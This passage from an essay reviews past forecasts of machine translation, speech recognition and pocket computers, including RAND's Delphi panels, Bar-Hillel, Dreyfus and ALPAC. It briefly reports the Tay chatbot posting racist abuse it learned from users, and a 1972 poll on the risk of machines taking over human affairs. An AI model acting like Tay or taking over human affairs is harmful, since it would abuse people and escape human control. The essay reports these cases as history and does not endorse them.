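Training the model on the Cray would have taken about three billion years. A smaller model might be enough for translation, but even one that needed a ten-thousandth of the training would have taken 300,000 years.

The other missing ingredient was text. Samuel had predicted in 1963 that most of the world's knowledge would be in machine-readable form, and by 1983 he saw word processors making this true of almost all new writing. He expected people to look things up in this text, but he doesn't seem to have considered that a computer could learn to talk by reading it.

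### Translation by telephone

Samuel's 1963 prediction about telephone translation is specific enough to compare with products on sale now. He said that automatic translation by telephone would be in use by 1984, though the cost and a gradual drift towards a universal language might keep it from general use. A caller would be able to dial anywhere in the world and talk to someone who spoke a different language, with "only a slight transmission delay".

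He allowed for the delay because languages put words in different orders. A Japanese sentence normally ends with its verb, whose ending shows whether the sentence is negative. In English, both come much earlier. A computer translating from Japanese into English must therefore wait for the end of the sentence or guess, however fast it is. Human interpreters at conferences also lag a few seconds behind the speaker, so a few seconds seems a fair reading of "slight".

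By 1983 no computers capable of free conversation were in use, and Samuel counted the prediction among his failures. He also called the drift towards a universal language "painfully slow", although he noted that he was speaking in English at a conference in a German-speaking country.

Consumers can now buy something close to what he described. Samsung added live translation of phone calls to its Galaxy phones in January 2024, and Google's Pixel phones also offer it. In February 2026 the American carrier T-Mobile announced a service that runs in the telephone network itself. According to T-Mobile's *America's Best Network Unleashes Another World First* (2026), a customer in the trial dials `*87*` during a call and can then talk to someone in any of more than 50 languages. The service works on any phone, including an old flip phone, and as Android Authority reported in *T-Mobile is building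 live call translation directly into its network*, only one of the two callers has to be a T-Mobile customer. Deutsche Telekom presented a similar assistant the same year (Fulde, *Deutsche Telekom reimagines phone calls with AI embedded in the network*, 2026). In September Vodafone and the equipment maker Ericsson reported a successful trial of their own (Baldock, *Vodafone and Ericsson trial AI-powered real-time translation and noise-free calls*, 2026).

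These companies have an interest in making the services sound finished. T-Mobile calls its translation "instantaneous" in the main announcement but "near real-time" in the small print, where it also declines to guarantee accuracy. The service excludes calls to the emergency number and the suicide and crisis line, where a mistake could be fatal. T-Mobile, Vodafone and Ericsson announced their systems without giving a delay in seconds or an error rate.

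Independent reports on earphones give a better idea of what this is like to use, although they mostly concern conversations in person. Apple introduced Live Translation for its AirPods in 2025. For *I Tested AirPods' Live Translation In Japan*, Jewiss (2026) used it for a week in coffee shops, stations and airports. The translation arrived a few seconds after the person spoke, it worked every time, and Jewiss never ordered the wrong thing. Answering was much harder, because a Japanese barista is unlikely to be wearing a translating earphone and the reply has to come from the traveller's phone, on its screen or through its speaker. The feature covers nine languages, counting regional variants together, and Apple still labels it a beta more than a year after its release.

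Ordering coffee is also an easy test, because the conversation is short and both people can guess most of it. Egbon (2026), in *How do translation earbuds actually work?*, calls the technology far from mature and advises buyers to expect less accuracy than manufacturers claim. Support for languages and devices is growing faster than evidence that the translations are good. The earphones that Cervantes (2026) tried in *The Timekettle LiveTalk earbuds can play audio, translate, and help you learn* handle 54 languages. Google's translation app can now keep translating in the background on Android phones or play the result through an iPhone's earpiece (GadgetBond, *Google Translate adds two handy live translation features*, 2026).

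On a reasonable reading, Samuel's telephone forecast came true between 2024 and 2026, 40 to 42 years late. The telephone suits translation well, since the network can translate in both directions and neither person has to hold out a screen. His qualification also fits, because the service is in use but not yet in general use. The reasons he gave for it fit less well. T-Mobile charged nothing during its trial, and reliability and the choice of languages are more important limits. His claim that a caller could talk to "anyone" is still false for speakers of most of the world's several thousand languages.

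### The pocket computer and other forecasts for 2000

Samuel ended the 1983 talk with new predictions for 2000. The best was a pocket computer that would "double as a telephone". It would connect by radio to its owner's home or office computer from any distance and work mainly as "a very smart terminal". It would probably not make video calls, because the equipment would still be too bulky.

IBM sold a pocket computer with a built-in telephone, the Simon, in 1994, and several other companies were selling them by 2000. Few people owned one by then, though mobile phones and electronic organisers were common, usually as separate devices. Smartphones didn't outsell simpler mobile phones until 2013. Samuel's date of 2000 was therefore six years too late for the first product and about thirteen years too early for mass use, a much smaller error than the one he made about conversation.

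Samuel's idea of a terminal has also held up well. When someone talks to ChatGPT on a phone, the phone sends the words by radio to a much larger computer that works out the reply. Samuel expected that computer to be in the owner's house, but it belongs to a company and sits in a data centre.

He was too cautious about memory. In April he predicted that a pocket computer in 2004 would have about 16,000 bytes and a home computer at least a million. By August he had brought the date forward to 2000 and raised the figures to 128,000 and ten million. Both were still too low, as the popular Palm organisers of 2000 had at least two million bytes and a good home computer had more than a hundred million. He correctly predicted a 32-bit home computer that could send and receive pictures. He was wrong that most home computers would run on batteries, and the machine that printed the morning paper before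 its owner got up never became common.

Speed, size and price had been improving steadily for years, so Samuel could forecast hardware by extending the trend and expect to be off by a few years or a factor of ten. He had no such trend for conversation, so his 1963 forecast depended on somebody making a discovery, and he had no way of knowing when that would happen.

By 1983 he seems to have accepted this. He said he was "much less sure" where AI would be in 2000 and left that prediction to his audience as an exercise. He made one exception, predicting that large central computers would offer expert advice to the public and learn from these exchanges, although a panel of experts would probably have to approve what they learned before other people could use it. In 2000 the public had search engines, and online shops that learned from purchases what to recommend, but no general adviser of this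 kind. The precaution was still sensible. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from people on Twitter without such a panel, and withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to post racist abuse.

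## Expert panels of 1964 to 1973 and the dates they gave

Samuel made his forecasts alone, but from 1964 researchers also asked groups of experts when machines would translate, teach and answer questions. The RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, ran the best-known exercise. Its panels expected automatic translation in the 1970s and a machine with a very high IQ by 1990. On one published scoring, their forecasts were too early by an average of about 35 years for language and about 19 years for looking up information. That difference is real, but its size depends on what counts as the arrival of a translator or an automatic library.

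### How a Delphi survey works

In a Delphi survey, organisers question experts in several rounds, show them the group's answers between rounds and report the median, or middle, answer. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists three basic features: the experts don't learn who gave which answer, the organisers control what information passes between rounds, and the group's opinion is expressed as a statistic. The method is meant to let experts hear facts and arguments they had missed, without pressure to agree with a famous colleague or defend an opinion they have already stated in public.

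In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the method to forecast up to fifty years ahead. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, 42 of them RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people per panel answered each one. A date from the study is therefore the median estimate of perhaps fifteen people, about half of them with ties to RAND.

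In the science panel's first round, for example, members named inventions they thought the world needed and could have within fifty years. The organisers turned the replies into a list of 49 items. In the second round, members divided 100 percentage points among a series of periods for every item, according to when they thought the event was likely to happen. The organisers used these figures to work out the year by which each member gave the event an even chance. For reliable weather forecasts, the median of these years was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988.

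The organisers treated that as a consensus and asked only whether anyone strongly disagreed. Where opinions were further apart, they asked people with unusual answers for their reasons and passed those reasons to the whole panel in the final round. They also reworded questions that seemed ambiguous, sometimes with large effects. The median date for widespread use of personality-altering drugs began at 2050, moved to 2000 after a change of wording, and ended at 1983. Gordon and Helmer couldn't tell how much of such a shift came from the new wording, the feedback or changes in who replied.

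### What the RAND panels expected of machines and language

Two panels gave dates for translation. The science panel's item was "automated language translators", with no mention of quality, while the automation panel's was a translator that used correct grammar. In a summary of the world of 1984, Gordon and Helmer expected automatic translating machines to be improving communication around the world, automated libraries to be finding and copying research material, and "sophisticated teaching machines" to be in general use. An earlier questionnaire had described these teaching machines as choosing the next question based on the pupil's last answer, so the panel was not forecasting a tutor that could hold a conversation.

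The boldest forecast about language was for a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150", with a median date of 1990. The automation panel had first considered when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". The organisers replaced this question with the IQ test, much as Turing had replaced the question of whether machines can think with his imitation game. In the last round they added that a machine would "comprehend" the test if it could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams.

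Neither panel's final list included a computer that people would talk to freely, although Samuel had predicted one only a year earlier. The science panel did give dates for two-way communication with extraterrestrials and for the use of telepathy. The closest suggestion was that people would use computers as "colleagues" rather than servants, which Gordon and Helmer included among the ideas that had surprised them. Because the experts drew up the lists themselves, the lists could include only possibilities that occurred to them, and neither panel mentioned confiding in a machine or keeping one for company.

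### Whether retrieval really came sooner than language

A published chart of the study's forecasts sets six of the medians beside the years when the technology supposedly arrived. Gordon and Helmer showed most of their medians only as peaks on graphs, without numbers, so the chart's dates were read off the graphs and could be slightly wrong. They can still be checked, because the graphs list events in date order and the text states some of the dates. Translators come between new lightweight materials (1971) and reliable weather forecasts (1975), which fits the chart's date of 1972. Grammatical translation, automatic libraries and legal look-up all come between 1974 and 1979, which also fits the chart. The text states the 1990 median for the IQ test directly.

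The years of arrival are less certain. The table compares the chart's dates with the start of the first regular service of each kind, which for most items was one that specialists used. Minus signs mark forecasts that were too late.

| Forecast | RAND median | Chart's arrival date | Timing error (years) | First regular service | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language translators | 1972 | 2015 | 43 | 1970 | −2 |
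| Translators with correct grammar | 1978 | 2015 | 37 | 1977 | −1 |
| Machine with an IQ score above 150 | 1990 | 2016 | 26 | about 2025 | 35 |
| *Average for language* | | | *35* | | *11* |
| Automatic libraries | 1976 | 1995 | 19 | 1980 | 4 |
| Automated legal look-up | 1978 | 1995 | 17 | 1973 | −5 |
| Central data store with wide access | 1980 | 2000 | 20 | 1972 | −8 |
| *Average for retrieval* | | | *19* | | *−3* |

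The US Air Force began using the program Systran to translate Russian documents in 1970. Its output was rough, but the science panel had not specified anything better. By 1977 a Canadian system, Météo, was translating weather bulletins from English into French with little need for correction, though it could translate hardly anything else. From 1972 Dialog sold access to large collections of research abstracts, and from 1973 lawyers could search the text of court decisions on Lexis. In 1980 Nexis began letting subscribers search and print newspaper articles, so it did look things up and reproduce them, though it was not a library in the ordinary sense.

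The IQ forecast moves the other way, to a later date, because the chart leaves out the score of 150 and describes only a machine that answers intelligence-test questions in English. On the usual scale, about one person in 2,300 scores that high, and no program in 2016 could have read a full test and done so well. Language models could take such tests by about 2023, and the best of them approached that score in roughly 2025. The date can't be exact, because a model's training text may have included published questions and their answers.

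With these later and earlier dates, language still lags behind retrieval by about 14 years, compared with about 17 on the chart, but the IQ test now accounts for nearly all of the gap. Without it, the two translation forecasts were on average a year and a half too late and the retrieval forecasts three years too late. AltaVista's Babel Fish, which meets a standard between the two, offered free translation to anyone on the web in 1997. Using that date for the first item alone lowers the chart's average for language from 35 years to 29.

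The chart's dates are the better guide to what most people would mean by a translator, a machine that can handle ordinary writing on almost any subject. By that standard, the panels were overconfident as well as early. Gordon and Helmer also asked for the year by which panellists would be 90 per cent sure of an event, and this was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year they gave for an even chance. For the first translation forecast, which was eight years ahead, that implies

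1964 + 1.8 × 8 ≈ 1978

and for the IQ test, 26 years ahead, it implies about 2011. If the ratio held for all six items, every one of them arrived after the panel would have been 90 per cent sure of having it, the retrieval items by six to nine years and the first translators by 37.

RAND's 2020 retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, counts automated translators among the predictions that came true. The technology did arrive, but the retrospective ignores the timing, and a forecast for 1972 is of little use to a planner if the technology arrives in 2015.

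The retrieval forecasts had an advantage because they depended on technologies that were already improving steadily, such as storage, processing and data links. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, also found this advantage in a separate set of forecasts from 1967, where about 80 per cent of those about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost that were visible at the time. Translation used the same hardware, but cheaper storage didn't enable a program to work out which meaning of an ambiguous word the writer intended.

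### Polls of AI researchers in 1972 and 1973

The RAND panels covered many subjects, and few of their members worked on thinking machines. In 1972, Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. He reported the poll in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). Unlike a Delphi survey, it did not use repeated rounds. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting how fast the field would develop, so all anyone could do was record samples of opinion.

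The main question in the 1972 poll was how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at the level of an adult human. Most answers were fifty years or more. ChatGPT opened to the public fifty years later, in 2022. The match is partly a coincidence, because fifty was a round number and ChatGPT in 2022 could not match an adult at everything. Machines in December 2026 do much of an adult's intellectual work but little of the physical work, so those who chose more than fifty years may also prove right. Still, as a group these researchers made much better predictions than Simon, or than Minsky in 1967.

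The poll is also evidence that not everyone in early AI expected quick success. Muehlhauser places the peak of excitement about AI between 1956 and 1973, but argues that people often exaggerate how extreme it was. Michie's respondents answered near the end of that period, after several failures. Michie called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" for machine translation. A poll in 1962 might have produced much earlier dates.

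Michie also asked about social effects. Most respondents thought success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither. About half of those who answered a question on machines eventually taking over human affairs called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". None of these opinions had a date, so they can't be scored as forecasts. But they show that a large minority of the people building the technology took the possibility of a takeover seriously in 1972.

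A working party that met at Lake Como in June of that year, supported by the Rockefeller Foundation, had more specific expectations. Its members worried that people in cities would come to depend on computer systems that nobody could fully understand or control. They suggested that auditors examine programs and that other programs teach people how to use the systems. They also expected benefits for writers, composers and hobbyists, who might publish their own work, and for older people who wanted to learn new skills. Michie's account gives no dates for these expectations either, but self-publishing is now routine, and the worry looks well founded because developers have a limited understanding of their own language models.

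A third survey was meant to fix one of the weaknesses of the RAND study. Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler of Lockheed, and Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum of the Stanford Research Institute, described imaginary products that progress in AI might make possible. In a Delphi survey for *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), they asked AI experts to predict when each product would exist as a prototype and as a commercial version. The experts also judged how possible and how desirable the applications and their consequences were.

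The RAND panels had to give a single date for both a translator in an Air Force office and one that anyone can buy. A separate question about desirability is also useful because it lets experts say that they expect a product but think it a bad idea. Without that question, an expert who disliked a product might show it by giving a late date.

Asking about each product separately also suits a field in which progress is uneven. Firschein and colleagues thought machines were still far from the complexity of human thought, but they still asked about narrower products that might affect society much sooner. Michie's question about adult intelligence could not have covered those products.

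### Sackman's attack on the method and the case for it

The harshest criticism of Delphi came from inside RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 studies and compared usual practice with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments on people, including those of the American Psychological Association. He concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended that governments and companies stop using it until experiments showed that it worked.

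Sackman argued that the organisers chose "experts" without any consistent definition, and that in many cases experts and laymen gave indistinguishable answers. He added that vague questions produced ambiguous results, and that the published medians made panellists' snap judgements on complicated issues look like systematic predictions. He also argued that the agreement between rounds was often "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Panellists who learn that most of the others disagree with them may move towards the majority simply because it is the majority.

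The RAND study supports some of Sackman's criticism. Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for something that would develop gradually. Translation is a clear example. They also conceded that they hadn't pressed people with unusual views hard enough for their reasons. But some of Sackman's claims went beyond his evidence. He acknowledged that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable, and he didn't compare the method systematically with other ways of forecasting.

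The best defence of Delphi rests on that comparison. Gordon and Helmer had argued ten years earlier that governments and companies would make long-range plans whatever anyone thought of forecasting, and would rely on somebody's intuition to do so. Most objections to Delphi apply even more strongly to a committee or a single adviser. Later experiments at RAND gave this some support. On questions whose answers the researchers could check, anonymous feedback made group estimates more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion tended to make them less accurate. Those experiments don't settle the matter for forecasts, because panellists can't have the partial knowledge of a future discovery that they may have of an existing fact.

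Delphi can also be compared with methods other than committees. Mullins, in *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts*, describes an earlier evaluation of technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense, in which forecasts that used quantitative information were more accurate than those made by other methods. This result supports extending a measured trend where one exists, which Samuel could do for hardware but not for conversation.

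Another defence accepts that the dates will often be wrong. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, argues that a forecast should be judged by how well it separates genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. The IQ forecast did badly even by that standard. In the third round, the middle half of the panel's answers ran from 1985 to 2025, with a median of 1995. In the fourth, it ran from 1984 to 2000, with a median of 1990. The clearer definition of "comprehend" may explain part of the change. But the panel's answers had become less accurate as they converged, and the new range excluded both 2016 and 2025, which the old one had included.

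## Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus on why machines would not master language

While RAND's panels expected automatic translation in the 1970s, some well-informed critics predicted that it would come much later or never. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) that no program could choose between the meanings of an ordinary word as a reader does. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus extended the argument to everyday language in general. Both were right that programs built from hand-written rules would fail, but wrong to claim that no digital computer could succeed.

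### The promises after the 1954 demonstration

The sceptics were answering claims that began on 7 January 1954, when Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian. An operator who knew no Russian punched sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 printed an English translation every six or seven seconds. According to *Electronic Translation* (Journal of the Franklin Institute, 1954), which largely repeats IBM's press release, the machine translated more than sixty sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules.

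One of the rules was for choosing between two meanings of a word. The Russian *o* can mean "about" or "of". Its dictionary code, 141, was an instruction to look back for a word coded 241 or 242. The program printed "about" after 241 and "of" after 242. The linguists had coded *nauka*, "science", as 242, so *nauka o* came out as "science of". This method works if a nearby word shows which meaning is right and somebody has coded that word in advance. The linguists could ensure both because they had chosen the sentences.

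Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" machines might well be translating in important areas of several languages. He thought a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical writing. He also warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. A *New York Herald Tribune* reporter went further, predicting that the machine would eventually translate a sentence about a woman who taxis her plane on the apron and goes home to do housework, choosing the right senses of "taxi" and "apron". Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, found no evidence that the researchers had promised this.

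Dostert's forecast was for 1957 to 1959. By 1963 Georgetown had installed working systems at two nuclear research laboratories, one in Tennessee and one in Italy, so he was only four to six years early if rough translation from Russian counts. He was nearly sixty years early if the machine had to handle ordinary writing on almost any subject, which the chart of RAND's forecasts dated to 2015.

### The box in the pen

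According to Bar-Hillel's 1960 survey of machine translation, about 150 people in the United States were working in the field by 1958, at a cost of roughly $1.5 million a year. MIT had hired him in 1951 to study the field's prospects. His argument about ambiguity, in an appendix to the survey, uses a very short story about a boy called John, who is very happy when he finally finds his toy box. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen."

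Bar-Hillel's example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," about a boy who has found his toy box. He assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Every reader chooses the enclosure without thinking, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

Bar-Hillel began by disputing Warren Weaver's suggestion that a machine could settle a word's meaning by examining enough of the words on either side. Weaver was a mathematician whose 1949 memorandum helped to start the field. Bar-Hillel replied that this method works for intelligent readers, who use their own knowledge as they read. The same nearby words can appear with different meanings of a word. In "The pen was in the inkstand" the pen is for writing, but in "The inkstand was in the pen" it is an enclosure. A program that chose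 the writing tool whenever it found "inkstand" nearby would get the second sentence wrong.

Readers of the story about John need to know how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, and dictionaries don't include that fact. When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, a requirement he called "utterly chimerical".

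Even an encyclopedia would leave out most of what people know. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might be able to make the same inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it do so when a person would.

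He didn't know how often such sentences occur, and admitted that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they occurred sometimes, a translation service that claimed human quality would need a human editor. He also warned that researchers were misjudging how close they were. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible renderings. A program that settled sixteen of the words and left three choices for each of the other four would reduce these to

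3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

which looks like near-complete success. Bar-Hillel compared this to the "80% fallacy". The last fifth of the job would take many times the effort of the rest, and a few per cent would stay out of reach whatever anyone did.

Bar-Hillel's argument is much weaker support for the claim about every imaginable program than for the modest forecast that high-quality automatic translation would not come in the foreseeable future. Bar-Hillel (1962) nevertheless wrote that the quality of automatic translation "will never approach" that of qualified human translators. He had been more careful in another passage of the 1960 survey, quoted by Dreyfus, where he doubted that machines would ever translate consistently well unless their programs enabled them to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word".

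Bar-Hillel could also be too optimistic. In 1959 he passed on an estimate that a reliable machine for reading printed pages was about five years away. Dreyfus noted in 1965 that no such machine had yet appeared. In 1976, about twelve years after the estimated date, Ray Kurzweil's company introduced a machine that could read most ordinary typefaces.

### ALPAC and the money for translation

In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation on whether to keep funding this research. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had challenged Minsky's optimism in 1961. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect".

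The committee printed four programs' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. The Air Force's program turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics", because Russian uses one word for both cell and cage and another for both tissue and fabric. A second program translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". Bar-Hillel had described mistakes of this kind, but he had expected fewer of them in scientific prose such as this article.

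ALPAC also cited a test in which people reading unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21 per cent slower than those reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Editing made the translations more readable but removed the savings. The Air Force spent $36 per thousand Russian words on machine translation with human editing, while outside contractors charged $33 for human translation. There was also no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

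ALPAC thought a sudden or quick success "very unlikely" but did not say that machines would never translate. It printed the view of Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT, that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day. Yngve had written elsewhere that this would require a machine that could "understand" what it was translating. The committee supported further research on language for its scientific value, and Pierce recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on it.

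The public mostly heard that machine translation had failed. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, but that people exaggerate its effect. Georgetown had received no funding since 1963, and projects at three other universities had closed before the report appeared. Work at the University of Texas continued until 1975. Nelson (1967), reporting on ALPAC for *Science*, wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose" and found that only a few American institutions still had projects.

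ALPAC's forecast about machine translation of general text without human editing was correct for decades. Its forecast about the usefulness of rough translation was less accurate. The committee considered only what the American government needed from Russian documents, and even for that purpose the Air Force adopted Systran four years later. The funding cuts may have helped the first forecast come true by slowing research, but they can't explain most of the delay, because the methods that eventually worked needed far more computing power and digital text than anyone had in the 1970s.

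### How well machines translate now

Current language models correctly translate the sentence about the box and the pen. It is no longer a good test, because linguists have discussed it in print since 1960 and the models have probably learned from those discussions. Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed a better test in 2011. Given a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the program must identify whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer, so the program needs much the same knowledge of sizes as a reader of Bar-Hillel's story.

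In a 2016 contest the best program got 58 per cent of such questions right, not much better than guessing. By 2019 language models were getting about 90 per cent. Accidental clues in the wording explained some of this improvement, but leading models later scored nearly as well as people on a larger set of questions designed to exclude those clues.

A model that learns to predict words also learns a good deal about which objects fit inside which others, because the way people describe boxes, suitcases and playpens depends on how big those things are. Nobody had to write Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia to solve the problem. Weaver's suggestion also worked better than Bar-Hillel expected, since language models use the surrounding words, often thousands of them, to settle a word's meaning. But Bar-Hillel was right that context alone would not be enough, because the models can use it only by drawing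 on what they learned in training.

Machines took longer to translate whole documents well than single sentences. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its translations of Chinese news into English were as good as those of professionals. Researchers in Zurich and Edinburgh soon showed that professional translators still preferred the human versions when judging whole articles. By 2025 the organisers of WMT, the field's main annual contest, were choosing difficult texts because easy ones no longer tested the best systems well enough. That November Amazon began offering self-published authors automatic translation of whole books between English and Spanish and from German into English. In 1954 Dostert had said that something very similar was not yet possible.

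Machine translation is still much worse, however, in languages with little text online, such as Maasai. Translation agencies routinely pay people to correct machine output, especially in contracts and medical documents, where a mistake could do serious harm. Bar-Hillel recommended this division of labour in 1960.

High-quality automatic translation of ordinary prose in the most widely used languages arrived sometime between 2018 and 2025, so Bar-Hillel's forecast for the foreseeable future held for about sixty years. His claims about what no imaginable program could do and about machines never approaching human quality have proved wrong. The condition he attached in the survey has held up best, because the machines that succeeded could learn.

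I. J. Good kept changing his dates for an ultraintelligent machine, but a forecast he made in 1962 has held up better because it has no date. He wrote that people would be able to command computers in ordinary language if and only if near-perfect machine translation was possible. Both tasks require a machine to work out what a sentence means in context, so progress on one should bring progress on the other. That is roughly what happened. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 as a design for translation, and within a few years it was the basis of chatbots that follow typed instructions.

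Good's "only if" was too strict. By 2011, phones were obeying simple spoken commands while machine translation was still poor, and a person can rephrase a command that goes wrong. But the ability to obey commands about almost anything arrived within a few years of good machine translation, and Good had linked the two before either existed.

### Pierce on speech recognition

In 1969, three years after the ALPAC report, Pierce wrote in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* that general-purpose speech recognition seemed far away and that special-purpose recognition was severely limited. He thought a machine that typed whatever people said would need to know the language almost as well as a native speaker. He also accused most researchers of behaving like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" who built one device after another without learning much from any of them.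 Bell Labs stopped its own work on speech recognition while he was in charge.

Pierce was right about the timing. Software that could take dictation at normal speed went on sale to the public in 1997, 28 years after he wrote. In 2016 Microsoft reported that its system made about as many mistakes as professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations. The model that led a public ranking of English speech recognisers in July 2025 still got about 6 per cent of words wrong on average, but about 10 per cent in recordings of meetings, where people interrupt each other and sit far from the microphone.

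Pierce's reason was only partly right. The dictation software of 1997 relied on statistics about which sounds and words tend to follow one another, which researchers had collected from large amounts of recorded speech and text. It worked better than he expected, even though it had nothing like a native speaker's knowledge. His complaint about method was fairer. When the US military began to fund the field again in the 1980s, it made research groups test their systems on the same recordings, so that everyone could see which ideas worked.

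### Dreyfus on rules, situations and bodies

Dreyfus wrote his 1965 paper for RAND, where colleagues had just surveyed experts on when translating machines would arrive. He quoted Bar-Hillel's box-and-pen example at length and argued that the problem was worse than Bar-Hillel had said, because even if the facts people know were finite and a machine could store them all, it could not search them every time it met an ambiguous word.

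A short list of facts would not help either, because people don't use language according to strict rules. "Stand near me" means something different to a child in a crowd than to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, where physicists tested explosives and "near" might mean a mile away. Listeners work out what the speaker is trying to do and interpret the phrase as precisely as that purpose requires. Dreyfus called this ability ambiguity tolerance and thought no digital computer could have it.

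Dreyfus next argued that interpreting words is circular. A word's meaning depends on its context, but the context consists of other words whose meanings also depend on context. People can start with a slightly vague sense of each word and refine them all together. Dreyfus thought a computer could handle only definite pieces of information, so it would have to settle the meanings of the other words before it could settle the meaning of any one.

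Bar-Hillel had left open the possibility that a learning machine would succeed, but Dreyfus argued against it. If a teacher points at a table and says "brown", a child might take the word to mean the table's colour, its shape, its size or the table itself. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, Dreyfus argued that the child can work out which is meant only by sharing some of the teacher's activities and goals. He concluded that learning a language requires the same human abilities as using one, so a machine that lacked them could not acquire them by learning. In a table of intelligent activities, he put the translation of natural language in a group he described as "totally intractable" for digital computers, and he entered "None" for the kinds of program suited to that group.

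The paper mentions the body only in a footnote, without defending the idea. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus made the body central to his argument. He argued that people rarely have to work out which facts matter, because their bodies, needs and situation already make some things stand out. People also share a background of skills and customs that they have never put into words. A programmer who tried to state this background as rules would need more rules for when to apply them, and still more rules for applying those.

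### Whether language models refute Dreyfus

Language models have no bodies, needs or upbringing, and they run on digital computers, yet they can translate and have passed Turing's test. On this reading, Dreyfus was wrong, because learning did overcome the problems he said it could not.

The way a transformer works also answers Dreyfus's argument from circularity. It represents each word as a long list of numbers and revises these lists in stages, each time using the surrounding words, so no word's meaning has to be settled before the others. The meanings become clearer together, much as Dreyfus said they do for people, although every step is exact arithmetic on a digital machine.

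In Dreyfus's defense, he was attacking hand-written rules, which failed largely for the reasons he gave. Muehlhauser expected the 1965 paper to be poor, but concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct and that AI researchers had hardly answered them. Dreyfus also wrote that people learn from examples how to do things such as using language, and do them "without appeal to rules". Language models are closer to that description than to anything programmers were building in 1965. A defender can add that the models learned from text written by people, who have bodies and needs, so they may rely on a human background that they could never have acquired alone.

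The two readings differ mainly over what Dreyfus meant by a digital computer. Muehlhauser takes him to mean one programmed with the methods of the time, and thinks he was careless about saying so. Much of Dreyfus's paper supports this. He writes in the summary that significant progress must await "computers of an entirely different sort", and he praises Shannon for suggesting that translation might need a new kind of machine. In 1963 Shannon had made a similar point about programs, writing that first-rate translation would require some primitive notion of meaning, and that this might take time and "significant innovation". Shannon's forecast was better than Dostert's or Dreyfus's because he explained the difficulty without ruling out a solution.

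But the charitable reading doesn't fit everything Dreyfus wrote. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain, but dismissed the idea because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. He did not foresee something in between, an ordinary digital computer whose programmers write only the learning procedure and let the machine find the patterns of language. His claim about learning was also general, and it was false as a forecast of what machines could do.

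Dreyfus's prediction that machines would not master language by the methods then in use therefore held up well, but his prediction that they would not master it at all held up poorly. His argument that language requires a body also has to be split in two. Machines without bodies can translate and hold a conversation, so neither task requires a body. Dreyfus might reply that the machines still don't understand what they are saying, but that is no longer a forecast anyone can check by watching what they do.

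## Licklider's forecast of the computer as a working partner

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider predicted that people and computers would think through problems together, with people setting the goals and computers doing the routine work. He was largely right about the kind of help people would want. But his date for speech input was about twenty years too early, and he didn't foresee that most of what people type to a chatbot would have nothing to do with their jobs.

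### How Licklider divided the work

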